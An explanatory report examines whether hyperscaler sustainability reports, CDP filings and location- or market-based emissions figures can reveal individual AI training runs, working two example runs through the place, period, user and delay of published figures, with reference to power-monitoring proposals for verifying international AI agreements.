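# What company sustainability reports and EU data-center energy reporting reveal about individual AI workloads

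## What a public energy figure must show to reveal a training run

A data center is a building or campus that houses large computer systems and the equipment that powers and cools them. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centers in the United States used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, about 4.4% of the country's consumption. Some of that electricity goes to training runs, continuous computations lasting weeks or months that each produce one AI model. The rest goes to other workloads. A workload is any identifiable computing job or service, such as running a finished model to answer chatbot users, which the industry calls inference.

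Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the main hyperscalers (companies that run very large fleets of data centers), publish yearly figures for their electricity use and emissions. Since 2024, EU law has also required data centers to report their energy use. Whether an outsider can spot one large training run in these records, and how long after the run, depends mostly on how finely the figures are broken down by place, period and user.

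### Why electricity counts as a sign of training

A very large computation on AI chips requires a great deal of power, so researchers have studied whether governments could use energy data to check each other's compliance with limits on AI development. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) proposed searching electricity grid data for unauthorized data centers and training runs. They reasoned that energy use is directly related to the amount of computation, and noted that economists already use energy data to check economic statistics. They also conceded that detecting an unauthorized training run might require more precise measurements than detecting a data center.

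Power monitoring has since become common in proposals for international AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found it in five. One of the five, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), explains the physical basis for monitoring power. An H100, the Nvidia chip that is the field's usual unit of computing capacity, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines to supply it.

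That argument works well for finding big buildings but less well for determining what goes on inside them. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a utility would look for a high, continuous load with little difference between day and night, and they note that cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and factories with continuous processes have the same pattern. They cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. A big, steady load is therefore weak evidence of AI and even weaker evidence of training.

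Distinguishing training from other AI work requires much more detailed power data than a yearly total. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged it likely difficult to classify chip activity from power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the observer. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, are more hopeful. In their simulations, a facility meter read at least twice a second could identify training because the chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and a lighter phase of exchanging results. Their data were synthetic, so the method still needs testing at a real site. Two readings a second produce about 63 million readings a year, which a public yearly total reduces to one number.

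*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing power meters inside AI data centers and checking whether the computing an operator declares matches what the meter readings imply. Such schemes give inspectors the right to enter the site, or at least access to the utility's data, while the public has only the figures that companies and governments choose, or are required, to release.

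### Power, energy and who holds the meter

Power is the rate at which a facility draws electricity, usually measured for data centers in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a facility that draws 1 MW for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 1,000 MWh, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is 1,000 GWh.

News about AI data centers usually gives a site's power capacity, the most it can draw at any moment. Sustainability reports give the energy a site used over a year. Converting between the two requires assuming how much of its capacity the site used on average, which outsiders rarely know.

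A second conversion is between a facility's total energy and the energy that its computing equipment uses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the first divided by the second. At a PUE of 1.2, a facility uses 120 MWh for every 100 MWh that reach the computers, and cooling and electrical losses account for most of the difference. Analysts call the power that the computers draw IT power. When there is no better evidence about a site, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators, so 100 MW of IT power could mean a peak of 120 MW or 140 MW for the whole facility. Epoch AI is a research organization that estimates the computing power and energy behind AI, and its estimates are widely used on this subject because companies disclose so few figures of their own.

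PUE counts network switches, ordinary processors and the servers' own fans as computing equipment, so a low PUE does not mean that nearly all the electricity reaches the AI chips. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the chips' share at less than half of an AI data center's power use.

A public energy figure also depends on who counts the electricity. A company that owns its data center normally pays the utility and knows the total. A company may also lease a whole building from a developer and run it much as an owner would. In colocation, a data center operator rents space and power to other companies, which install their own equipment. The operator knows how much electricity the building uses, and each tenant knows roughly how much its own machines use. The same electricity can appear in the operator's published total, the tenant's, both or neither, depending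 on the accounting rules each follows.

One campus can mix these arrangements. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) describes an Ohio site where Meta computes in its own buildings, in weatherproof tents and in a building owned by the colocation company QTS. Vantage, another colocation company, has more buildings under construction there. A figure for "Meta's data centers in New Albany" could cover very different amounts of equipment depending on which of these facilities it includes.

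Cloud customers rent computing capacity in buildings they don't own, usually on chips they don't own either. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity used by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In such cases, one company trains the model and another reports the electricity.

### Two example runs

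Two illustrative runs make it possible to test every kind of record against the same load. The small example run draws 100 MW for 100 days. The large example run draws 500 MW for 120 days. Both figures mean power at the facility's meter, cooling included. The energy follows by multiplication:

- 100 MW × 100 days × 24 hours = 240,000 MWh, or 240 GWh
- 500 MW × 120 days × 24 hours = 1,440,000 MWh, or 1,440 GWh

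| | Small example run | Large example run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the meter | 100 MW | 500 MW |
| Power of the computing equipment, at a PUE of 1.2 | 83 MW | 417 MW |
| Duration | 100 days | 120 days |
| Energy | 240 GWh | 1,440 GWh |
| Same energy spread over a full year | 27 MW | 164 MW |
| Share of US data-center electricity in 2023 | 0.14% | 0.8% |

The small run is about the size of one that has already happened. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 310 GWh. Epoch multiplies 246 million chip-hours (hours of work by a single H100 chip) by the chip's maximum draw of 700 watts, then by 2.03 to include the other computing hardware and by a PUE of 1.2 to include cooling and losses. It then takes three quarters of the result, because chips in training typically average about that share of their peak draw. The least reliable input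 is the number of chip-hours, which rests on public statements by xAI that Epoch calls vague. Even if that number were off by a third in either direction, 240 GWh would still be a reasonable round figure for a frontier run (a run that produces one of the most capable models of its time).

Other evidence points to the same size. *Scaling Intelligence*, an August 2025 white paper from the electricity research institute EPRI, written with Epoch AI, puts the largest training runs at more than 100 MW. It reports that many of these runs now last over 100 days and that their power demand has grown 2.2-fold a year.

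The large run is more of a projection. If the biggest runs drew a little over 100 MW in the summer of 2025 and the growth rate held, they would draw about 220 MW a year later and reach 500 MW around the second half of 2027. Data on actual models do not yet show the rise to 220 MW. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the record in Epoch's database of AI models, and as of August 2026 the estimate was still "over one hundred megawatts". Poleg warns, however, that few models have power estimates and that the record may change as Epoch adds more. The run's 120-day length fits Epoch's expectation that runs will lengthen by only 10–20% a year from now on, because developers do not want to wait longer for a result.

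The 500 MW figure is already a fair test because sites that large exist. In November 2026, Epoch's ranking put Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 MW of IT power, Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Any of the three could house the large example run. These are estimates, mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Still, sites are clearly getting larger, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

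### Four tests for a published figure

A published energy figure can reveal a training run only if a reader can separate the run from everything else in the figure, and this is useful only if the figure appears in time. The four tests are how small a place the figure covers, how short a period it covers, whether it separates one user or job from another, and how soon it is published. The first three make up the figure's resolution, which is the smallest place, period and user that a reader can tell apart.

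**Place.** A run is easier to see against a small total. A campus of New Carlisle's size running at full capacity all year with a PUE of 1.2 would use about 10,900 GWh. The large example run would account for 13% of that, and the small one for 2%. The large run would be less than 1% of the electricity used by all US data centers in 2023, a share that ordinary growth could easily hide. But figures for single sites are scarce. Eric Masanet, a professor at the UCSB Bren School, told Congress that most US operators do not publish the energy demand of individual facilities and typically combine their data by company or region.

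Even a good figure for one campus can leave out part of a run. Epoch notes in its work on training power that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses at once. A 500 MW run split evenly over four sites would add 125 MW to each, and someone would have to combine the four figures to see the whole run.

**Period.** A yearly total combines a site's electricity use from every hour of the year, so it doesn't show when the site used the electricity. The large example run uses 1,440 GWh. A training run could use that much by drawing 500 MW for 120 days or 1,000 MW for 60 days. A chatbot service would use the same amount by drawing a steady 164 MW all year (1,440 GWh divided by 8,760 hours). A reader can't distinguish these cases from the yearly total alone.

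Comparing one year with the next doesn't help much either. An increase of 1,440 GWh is equally consistent with a large training run and with a new building that opened in January and served customers all year.

Monthly figures would reveal more. In a 30-day month, the run would add 360 GWh and the steady service 118 GWh, and after four months the run's contribution would drop to zero. But the site's own figures would show that drop only if the chips then stood idle. Epoch puts the capital cost of Meta's Ohio campus at $17.8 billion for 471 MW of IT power. An operator that has spent that much will use the same machines for the next job, so the load may hardly change when one model is finished and another begins.

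**User and job.** Even a figure for one campus and one month combines everything that ran there. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. A meter for the whole campus, however accurate, would give only their combined energy use.

Even when a site has a single user, its energy figure can combine many jobs. Epoch estimates that AI power demand splits roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. According to Ostrovsky's overview, the final runs that produce released models take less than a quarter of the spending on research computing at each of three developers, including OpenAI. Much of the rest goes into trial runs and models that are never released, and these can look the same as a final run on a power meter. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center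 can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, reports that the largest data center at the end of 2025 had the capacity for more than 20 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, so one energy figure could cover many training runs.

OpenAI's capacity shows why the tests of place and user both matter. The company had an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Running at full power for a year, that capacity would use about 16,600 GWh before cooling, and the large example run would account for less than 9% of that. A published total for OpenAI alone would therefore help only modestly to reveal the run. Its cloud partners' electricity reports help even less, because they combine OpenAI's use with that of every other customer.

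**Delay.** The reporting lag is the time from the end of a reporting year to the publication of the year's figures. The delay, which matters more here, is the time from the end of a training run to the publication of a figure that includes it. The two differ because a run can end at any point in the year, after which everyone has to wait for the year to finish before the lag even starts. In symbols, if L is the reporting lag in months and m is the number of months between the end of the run and the end of the reporting year, then

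delay = m + L

For a run that ends within the reporting year, m is between 0 and 12, so the delay is between L and L + 12 months. For example, if a company reports by calendar year and publishes at the end of June, L is six months. The figure then appears six months after a run that ends on December 31 and fifteen months after a run that ends on March 31. For runs that end at random times of the year, the average delay is L + 6 months.

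The delay reaches the top of that range only if a run ends in the first days of January, after using nearly all its electricity in the previous year. If the whole run must fall inside one reporting year, the large example run can end no earlier than the 120th day, so its delay is at most about L + 8 months.

A run that spans the new year is split between two annual totals. Suppose the large example run starts on November 1 and ends on February 28. The first year's total then includes 732 GWh of the run, and the second year's includes 708 GWh. With a six-month lag, the first total comes out only four months after the run ends, and the second comes out a year after the first. Each total includes only about half of the run's energy, so readers of the earlier one have a smaller load to find.

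## Company-wide annual totals and CDP filings

The oldest public records of this kind are the yearly totals companies publish for all their operations, from data centers to offices. Companies first disclosed them voluntarily, largely to investors. CDP, a nonprofit that started in 2000 as the Carbon Disclosure Project, sent its first climate questionnaire to 500 of the world's largest companies in 2002, on behalf of 35 investors. Google kept its electricity use private until September 2011, when it reported using about 2.3 TWh in 2010, an average of roughly 260 MW. The large example run (500 MW for 120 days, or 1,440 GWh) would have used more than 60% as much electricity as Google did that year.

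Google has published environmental reports since 2016, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its electricity use has grown so much since then that the same run would now be a small part of the total.

### The totals up to 2025

Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) provides the clearest public series, listing the company's electricity use for six fiscal years, each ending on June 30. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures by subtraction and division.

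| Fiscal year | Electricity (TWh) | Increase (TWh) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.8 | – | – |
| 2021 | 13.6 | 2.9 | 26% |
| 2022 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 33% |
| 2023 | 23.6 | 5.4 | 30% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 6.3 | 27% |
| 2025 | 37.0 | 7.2 | 24% |

The 2025 total is equivalent to a steady draw of about 4,200 MW over the year, and the increase over 2024 is equivalent to a steady draw of 820 MW.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, used 44.0 TWh of energy in calendar 2025, including natural gas and other fuels, according to the schedules attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* gives the figure for electricity alone as 43.6 TWh. The two companies' "2025" totals overlap only from January to June because their reporting years differ.

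Meta puts its yearly data in a separate Environmental Data Index. Its *2025 Sustainability Report* (2025) leads with 2024 emissions of 8.2 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent after counting its clean-energy contracts and similar purchases, and 15.6 million tons without them. Amazon's reports have likewise led with its carbon footprint and the share of its electricity that it matches with renewable energy, rather than its total electricity use in megawatt-hours. A reader who starts from emissions or percentages has to estimate the company's total electricity use before comparing a single AI run with it. This gap matters for Amazon because its New Carlisle campus was at the top of Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking of data centers.

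### Why Google's growth was both 37% and 39%

News coverage of Google's latest report gave two growth rates for 2025. Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, wrote in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026) that electricity demand rose 37%, and Axios reported the same figure. New Project Media's headline gave 39%, alongside the company's total of 43.6 TWh.

The 39% belongs to the data centers. New Project Media explains in its article that data-center consumption rose by 11.8 TWh, "almost 39%". S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) gives a more exact 38.4%. These rates and the published totals are enough to work out the rest:

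| | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Increase (TWh) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 30.7 | 42.5 | 11.8 | 38.4% |
| Whole company | 31.8 | 43.6 | 11.8 | 37% |

Both rows have the same increase in TWh. Offices and other facilities used about 1.1 TWh in each year, so including them makes the starting figure larger and the percentage increase smaller.

The choice of row also affects comparisons with earlier years. Axios compared the 37% with a 27% rise the year before, but that 27% was for data centers alone, as Brandt wrote in *Read Google's 10th annual Environmental Report* (2025). Google's *2025 Environmental Report* (2025) gives 17% for the growth in data-center electricity in 2023. The comparable figures, all for data centers, are therefore 17%, 27% and 38%.

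### What a company counts as its own

Microsoft and Alphabet both use operational control to decide what to include, which means they count energy only from facilities they run, whether owned or leased. If OpenAI trains a model in a data center that Microsoft runs, the electricity counts toward Microsoft's total. If Microsoft rents computing capacity from another cloud company, the electricity would normally count toward that company's total.

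When a single AI run takes place in a leased (colocation) data center, its emissions can be split between two reporting categories. Companies report emissions from fuel they burn themselves as Scope 1, from energy they buy as Scope 2, and from everything else in their supply chain as Scope 3. In leased data centers, Alphabet counts the electricity for its own computing equipment in Scope 2. In 2025, it counted emissions from the building's overhead, such as cooling, in Scope 3 under leased assets, according to the schedules that Ernst & Young reviewed.

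If the large example run took place in such a building with a PUE of 1.2, Alphabet's equipment would use 1,200 GWh and the overhead would use another 240 GWh, as much as the entire small example run. Alphabet's energy total would leave out those 240 GWh if it follows the same boundary as its Scope 2 emissions.

Alphabet reported 555,000 tons of emissions in this category for 2025. Its other electricity averaged about 0.35 tons per MWh before counting clean-energy contracts. At that rate, 555,000 tons would come from about 1.6 TWh of overhead, which is more than the large example run uses. This estimate is rough because the grids serving these buildings may be cleaner or dirtier than Alphabet's average, and the company may have applied clean-energy contracts to them.

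### Estimates, restatements and limited assurance

Alphabet and Microsoft both use measured data where they have it and estimate the rest. Alphabet's measured data include monthly utility bills and meter readings, so its internal records are much more detailed than the one yearly figure it publishes. Where such data are missing, Alphabet estimates electricity use from a building's floor area and the typical electricity use per unit of area for that type of building. Microsoft similarly fills gaps in its emissions data using a facility's floor area or its capacity in megawatts.

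These methods may be good enough for a company total, but they can hide a training run completely. An estimate based on floor area is the same whether the chips in the building are training a model or sitting idle.

Published figures can also change later. Microsoft recalculates past years when it changes its methods, corrects significant errors, or buys or sells businesses. It includes an acquired company starting the year after the purchase closes, but reflects a sale in the year it happens. The current fact sheet includes the game publisher Activision Blizzard, which Microsoft bought in October 2023, where relevant. It is therefore safer to calculate growth from figures in the same edition, since a change in accounting could otherwise look like a change in electricity use.

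Accounting firms check the totals, though not very deeply. Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's figures for fiscal 2025, and Ernst & Young reviewed Alphabet's for calendar 2025. Both gave limited assurance, meaning they made inquiries, ran analytical checks and found no sign of a material error. The alternative, an examination, involves much more testing and ends in an opinion that the figures are right.

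Neither firm states how large an error it would consider material. A common rule of thumb for emissions inventories is 5%, so an error the size of the large example run, which is 3.9% of Microsoft's total, would not count as material. Microsoft publishes its electricity use to the nearest megawatt-hour, an amount the large run would use every seven seconds, but that precision is little evidence that the total is accurate.

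Deloitte's review also didn't cover earlier years or the electricity breakdown by region. Growth from 2024 to 2025 is therefore calculated from a 2025 figure that Deloitte reviewed and a 2024 figure that this review didn't cover.

### The example runs inside a yearly total

The two example runs would make up the following shares of the latest totals:

| | Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | Google, calendar 2025 |
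|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 37.0 TWh | 43.6 TWh |
| Increase on the year before | 7.2 TWh | 11.8 TWh |
| Small run as a share of the total | 0.65% | 0.55% |
| Large run as a share of the total | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Small run as a share of the increase | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Large run as a share of the increase | 20% | 12% |

A fifth of Microsoft's growth might look big enough to notice. To notice it, however, a reader would need to know how much Microsoft's electricity use would have grown without the run. Let T be the published total, F the reader's forecast of the total without the run, R the run's energy and e everything else that the forecast missed. Then

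T − F = R + e

The reader can calculate the left-hand side but can't separate it into R and e. The run is detectable only if e is small compared with 1.44 TWh.

Microsoft's annual totals give an idea of how large e can be. The following table compares three simple forecasts for fiscal 2025, each using only data through fiscal 2024, with the actual total of 37.0 TWh.

| Assumption for fiscal 2025 | Forecast (TWh) | Actual minus forecast (TWh) |
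|---|---|---|
| Same increase in TWh as in 2024 | 36.1 | +0.9 |
| Same percentage growth as in 2024 | 37.8 | −0.7 |
| Average percentage growth of 2022–2024 | 38.7 | −1.7 |

All three assumptions are reasonable, but the resulting predictions differ by about 2.6 TWh, nearly twice the energy of the large run. Microsoft used more electricity than one of them predicts, which might lead a reader to look for a hidden load, but less than the other two predict, even though a large run could still have taken place. A reader would have to predict the total to within about 0.7 TWh, or a tenth of the year's growth, for the run to be at least twice the typical forecasting error.

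How much of Google's 2025 data-center energy use appears unexplained depends on the forecast used for comparison. Assuming that growth would stay at 27% gives a forecast of 39.0 TWh. The actual figure was about 3.5 TWh higher, a gap more than twice the energy of the large run. But growth had already risen from 17% to 27%, and assuming another ten-point rise, to 37%, gives a forecast of 42.1 TWh, which is only 0.4 TWh below the actual figure.

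Even with a perfect forecast, a reader couldn't tell whether the extra electricity went to a training run or to a new building. The run might also add less than its full 1,440 GWh to the total, since the chips would probably have done other work without it.

Breaking the total down by region helps somewhat. Microsoft gives electricity for four regions:

| Region | Fiscal 2025 (TWh) | Increase on 2024 (TWh) | Small run as a share of the total | Large run as a share of the total |
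|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 20.9 | 4.3 | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 10.0 | 1.7 | 2.4% | 14% |
| Asia | 5.5 | 1.1 | 4.4% | 26% |
| Latin America | 0.66 | 0.07 | 36% | 218% |

The large run would have needed more than twice the electricity that Microsoft used in all of Latin America. If the figures are right, no run of that size took place in Microsoft's facilities there in fiscal 2025. Public totals are better for ruling out runs in this way than for detecting them, because ruling out a run requires no forecast. But the result is least useful for North America, where Microsoft uses the most electricity and where the three largest sites in Epoch's ranking are located.

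### Google's estimate of machine learning's share

These totals would be more informative if they showed machine learning separately, as Google researchers once did. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson and colleagues measured the energy Google used for machine learning during one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time, it was between 10% and 15% of the company's total, with about three fifths going to inference and two fifths to training.

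Training therefore accounted for roughly 4–6% of Google's energy. Google used about 18.3 TWh of electricity in 2021, so training at that share would have used about 0.7–1.1 TWh that year. The small example run would have been 1.3% of the company's electricity but between a fifth and a third of its training energy. An annual figure for training alone would still combine many runs, but it would exclude most of the other electricity that a reader now has to forecast.

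The estimate predates ChatGPT, so it is too old to apply to today's totals. Its three sample weeks would also miss a run that took place at another time of year. Google's more recent account is much less specific. Google wrote that AI was not the only reason its electricity use rose 27% in 2024, and named Google Cloud, Search and YouTube as other causes. It gave no percentage there for AI or for training.

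### What CDP's questions add

CDP's questionnaire asks for more geographic detail than most company reports provide. In the 2025 version, question 7.30.16 asks companies to break down their consumption of electricity, heat, steam and cooling by country or area. Question 7.20 asks which breakdowns of Scope 2 emissions a company can provide, and companies that choose facilities report the emissions of each one in question 7.20.2. Question 7.17.2 asks for Scope 1 emissions by facility, which would include those from a data center that generates its own power by burning gas on site.

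Companies answer the facility questions with emissions figures, so a reader would have to divide by the carbon intensity of the local grid to estimate electricity use. Companies can also avoid these questions more easily, by breaking down their emissions by business division or activity instead. The country question is more useful here because companies answer it in megawatt-hours.

Companies choose whether to make their CDP responses public. Registered users of CDP's website can read public responses, while nonpublic ones go to the investors or customers who requested them. Some companies also post their responses on their own sites.

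The additional detail gets less outside review. Ernst & Young reviewed the totals and regional emissions in Alphabet's schedules but expressed no conclusion on anything else in the company's CDP submission, so its assurance would not cover a country's electricity figure in that submission.

A company's electricity total for a country can amount to a figure for a single campus if the company has only one large site there. Microsoft comes close to this in two countries. Its fact sheet lists only one company-owned data center location in the Netherlands, Hollands Kroon, which used 1,291 GWh in fiscal 2025, and only one in Ireland, Dublin, which used 1,309 GWh. If Microsoft reported only a Dutch total, a reader who knew about Hollands Kroon could attribute most of the electricity to it, as long as the company's offices and leased data centers in the country used little.

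The small example run would be 19% of the Hollands Kroon figure, compared with 0.65% of Microsoft's total. The large run would exceed the Hollands Kroon figure, so it could not have happened there within that year.

This shortcut fails in countries where a company has many sites. The same Microsoft list has eleven locations in the United States, and a national figure would combine them with leased data centers and offices. Answers to CDP's country question are therefore least informative for the United States, where the largest known AI data centers are.

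Companies that report by calendar year also tend to submit their CDP answers later than they publish their own reports. In 2025, the deadline for scored responses was in mid-September, about eight and a half months after the end of 2024. If a company responds around that date, a country figure that includes a given run becomes available roughly 9 to 21 months after the run ends.

### How long the totals take to appear

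Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) covers the year to December 31, 2025, and Brandt announced its release six months later, on June 30, 2026. The lag was similar for the two previous years. The assurance letter for 2023 is dated July 2024 (Alphabet, 2024), and the one for 2024 is dated June 2025 (Alphabet, 2025).

Microsoft takes about twice as long to report, just over 12 months. Its fiscal 2025 ended on June 30, 2025, and the fact sheet contains a letter from Deloitte dated July 9, 2026, so the company cannot have published this edition before that date.

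Adding the wait until the end of the reporting year gives the delay after a run:

| | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting year ends | June 30 | December 31 |
| Reporting lag | about 12 months | about 6 months |
| Delay after a run | about 12–24 months | about 6–18 months |
| Average delay, for runs ending at random times | about 18 months | about 12 months |
| Delay if the whole large run falls in one reporting year | about 12–20 months | about 6–14 months |

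In 2026, both companies' totals appeared in the middle of the year, but Google's included six more months of electricity use.

Suppose a large example run used 1,440 GWh and ended on August 31, 2025. Google would include all of it in its total for 2025, which came out ten months after the run ended. Microsoft would split it between two fiscal years, with about 700 GWh in the total for fiscal 2025, published in July 2026 at the earliest, and the other 740 GWh in the total for fiscal 2026. If the lag stays the same, the fiscal 2026 total would appear around July 2027, 22 months after the run ended.

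## Market-based and location-based emissions since 2015

The accounting method behind a company's emissions figure affects how well a reader can convert tons of carbon dioxide back to megawatt-hours. Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), whose standards underlie voluntary climate reports and a growing number of mandatory ones. Since 2015, companies following its Scope 2 Guidance have calculated the emissions from their purchased electricity in two ways. Location-based emissions reflect the grids a company uses, and market-based emissions reflect the electricity contracts and certificates it has bought.

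### Two ways to count the same electricity

The location-based method multiplies the electricity used on each grid by that grid's average emissions per megawatt-hour, known as its emission factor:

location-based emissions = sum over all grids of (electricity used × grid factor)

The large example run would add 1,440,000 × 0.35 = 504,000 tons to the company's location-based emissions on a grid with a factor of 0.35 tons per MWh, and 360,000 tons on a grid with a factor of 0.25. The company's renewable energy purchases would not change either figure.

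The market-based method uses the emissions of the generators a company has contracts with. GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation* (2025), which proposes changes to the guidance, repeats the 2015 definition. Under it, a company can buy electricity bundled with a "contractual instrument" or the instrument alone ("unbundled"). The usual instrument is an energy attribute certificate, a tradable record that a generator produced one megawatt-hour from a given source. Americans call the renewable kind RECs, and Europeans call theirs guarantees of origin. One way to get them is through a long-term contract with a wind or solar farm.

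Each certificate from a wind or solar farm lets the company count one megawatt-hour as emission-free, which gives

market-based emissions = sum over all markets of (electricity used − certificates) × factor for the remainder

Suppose the company behind the large example run holds certificates for 1,300,000 MWh of the run's electricity. The other 140,000 MWh, at 0.35 tons each, produce 49,000 tons. If the company buys 140,000 more certificates, the run's market-based emissions drop to zero, though the chips use the same amount of electricity.

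The factor for the remainder should reflect the residual mix, which excludes clean electricity that other buyers have already claimed. Comprehensive residual factors exist only for Europe, according to the schedules that Ernst & Young reviewed for Alphabet. Elsewhere, Alphabet and Microsoft generally use the grid average, so the same clean megawatt-hour can lower two companies' reported emissions.

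### Microsoft's tenfold increase

Microsoft's market-based emissions rose from 259,090 tons in fiscal 2024 to 2,707,428 tons in fiscal 2025. Its electricity use rose 24% and its location-based emissions 21%. If market-based emissions had grown at the same rate as electricity use, they would have reached about 322,000 tons.

Most of the jump came from a change in purchasing. In February 2025, Microsoft stopped buying what it calls spot certificates, unbundled ones that it acquired under short-term agreements, and it left them out of its accounts for the whole fiscal year. ESG Dive, a trade publication, also linked the increase to this decision. The regional figures show how little the result has to do with electricity use:

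| Region | Growth in electricity use | Market-based emissions, fiscal 2024 (tons) | Market-based emissions, fiscal 2025 (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 26% | 1,325 | 1,232 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 21% | 25,052 | 623,832 |
| Asia | 26% | 232,566 | 2,048,573 |
| Latin America | 12% | 147 | 33,791 |
| Total | 24% | 259,090 | 2,707,428 |

Microsoft's electricity use in North America grew by 4.3 TWh, three times the energy of the large example run, while its market-based emissions there fell by 93 tons. In Asia, its electricity use grew by the same percentage, but its market-based emissions rose almost ninefold.

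Microsoft's reported totals don't reliably show how much of its electricity certificates leave uncovered. The company reports that it matched 34.5 of its 37.0 TWh with renewable purchases, which leaves 2.5 TWh. Dividing its 2.7 million tons of market-based emissions by 2.5 TWh gives 1.09 tons per MWh, about the emission rate of an old coal plant and nearly twice the average of the Asian grids Microsoft uses. The most likely explanation is that some of the matched purchases count toward the company's global renewable target but not toward its consumption in Asia or Europe, because the certificates come from another market.

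Alphabet's figures have a similar mismatch. The company reports obtaining 100% of its electricity from renewable sources in 2025, counted globally, but also reports 2.8 million tons of market-based emissions. Two thirds of those emissions are in Asia Pacific, which accounts for only 15% of the company's location-based emissions. Alphabet's market-based emissions are therefore highest in a region that does not have its largest computing load.

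### Turning location-based emissions back into electricity

Location-based emissions are more promising because they rise with consumption whatever the company buys. If M is the emissions figure and f the average grid factor, then the electricity is

E = M ÷ f

Microsoft publishes both M and E for four regions, and dividing one by the other gives the implied emission factor. For fiscal 2025, the factor is 0.300 tons per MWh in North America, 0.572 in Asia, 0.122 in Latin America, and 0.254 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined.

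Microsoft's past data can be used to test the method. The last column of the table gives the error from using one year's North American factor to convert the next year's emissions into electricity.

| Fiscal year | Electricity in North America (TWh) | Implied factor (tons per MWh) | Error when using the previous year's factor (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.0 | 0.356 | – |
| 2021 | 8.8 | 0.342 | −0.33 |
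| 2022 | 11.0 | 0.312 | −0.98 |
| 2023 | 13.8 | 0.322 | +0.48 |
| 2024 | 16.6 | 0.309 | −0.67 |
| 2025 | 20.9 | 0.300 | −0.62 |

Every error is larger than the small example run's 0.24 TWh. The average error is about 0.6 TWh, a bit less than half of the large run. These errors are close to a best case, since the reader knows the company's true electricity use in the previous year. To detect a run, the reader would still have to forecast what the total would have been without it.

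The average emission factor changes when grids become cleaner or dirtier and when a company builds more in one place than another. Microsoft applies a separate factor to each US subregion, so its North American average depends on how much electricity it uses in each. Its US factors for fiscal 2025 describe the 2023 grid, but this lag is less of a problem because a reader can reverse the calculation using the same factors.

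Alphabet's regional energy use is harder to estimate because the reviewed schedules list emissions by region but energy only as a global total. Its location-based emissions in North America were 11,669,400 tons in 2025. Applying Microsoft's factor of about 0.30 tons per MWh gives 38.9 TWh, while a factor of 0.35 gives 33.3 TWh. The 5.6 TWh difference is nearly four times the energy of the large example run.

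A percentage error in the factor produces about the same percentage error in the electricity. The large run is 3.7% of the 38.9 TWh total, so the factor would have to be accurate to within about 0.011 tons per MWh to keep the error no bigger than the run. For the small run, the margin would be about 0.0019 tons per MWh.

Microsoft's four regional emission factors don't fit Alphabet. Applying them to Alphabet's regional emissions gives 48.2 TWh of electricity, 4.6 TWh more than the 43.6 TWh the company used globally. If the whole error is in North America, Alphabet used about 34.3 TWh there, at a factor of 0.34. If its factors in the other three regions are also 10% higher than Microsoft's, the North American figure becomes 35.1 TWh. The 0.8 TWh difference between these two estimates is still more than three times the small run's electricity use.

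A published electricity total makes the regional estimate much better, but the large run would be 4.2% of the North American figure, compared with 3.3% of the global one. The regional calculation raises the run's share only slightly and adds its own error.

The conversion works best for a single site, because the reader needs only one grid factor, which is often public, and doesn't have to guess the company's mix of locations. The emissions that some companies report for individual facilities through CDP are therefore more useful than a regional total, as long as they are location-based.

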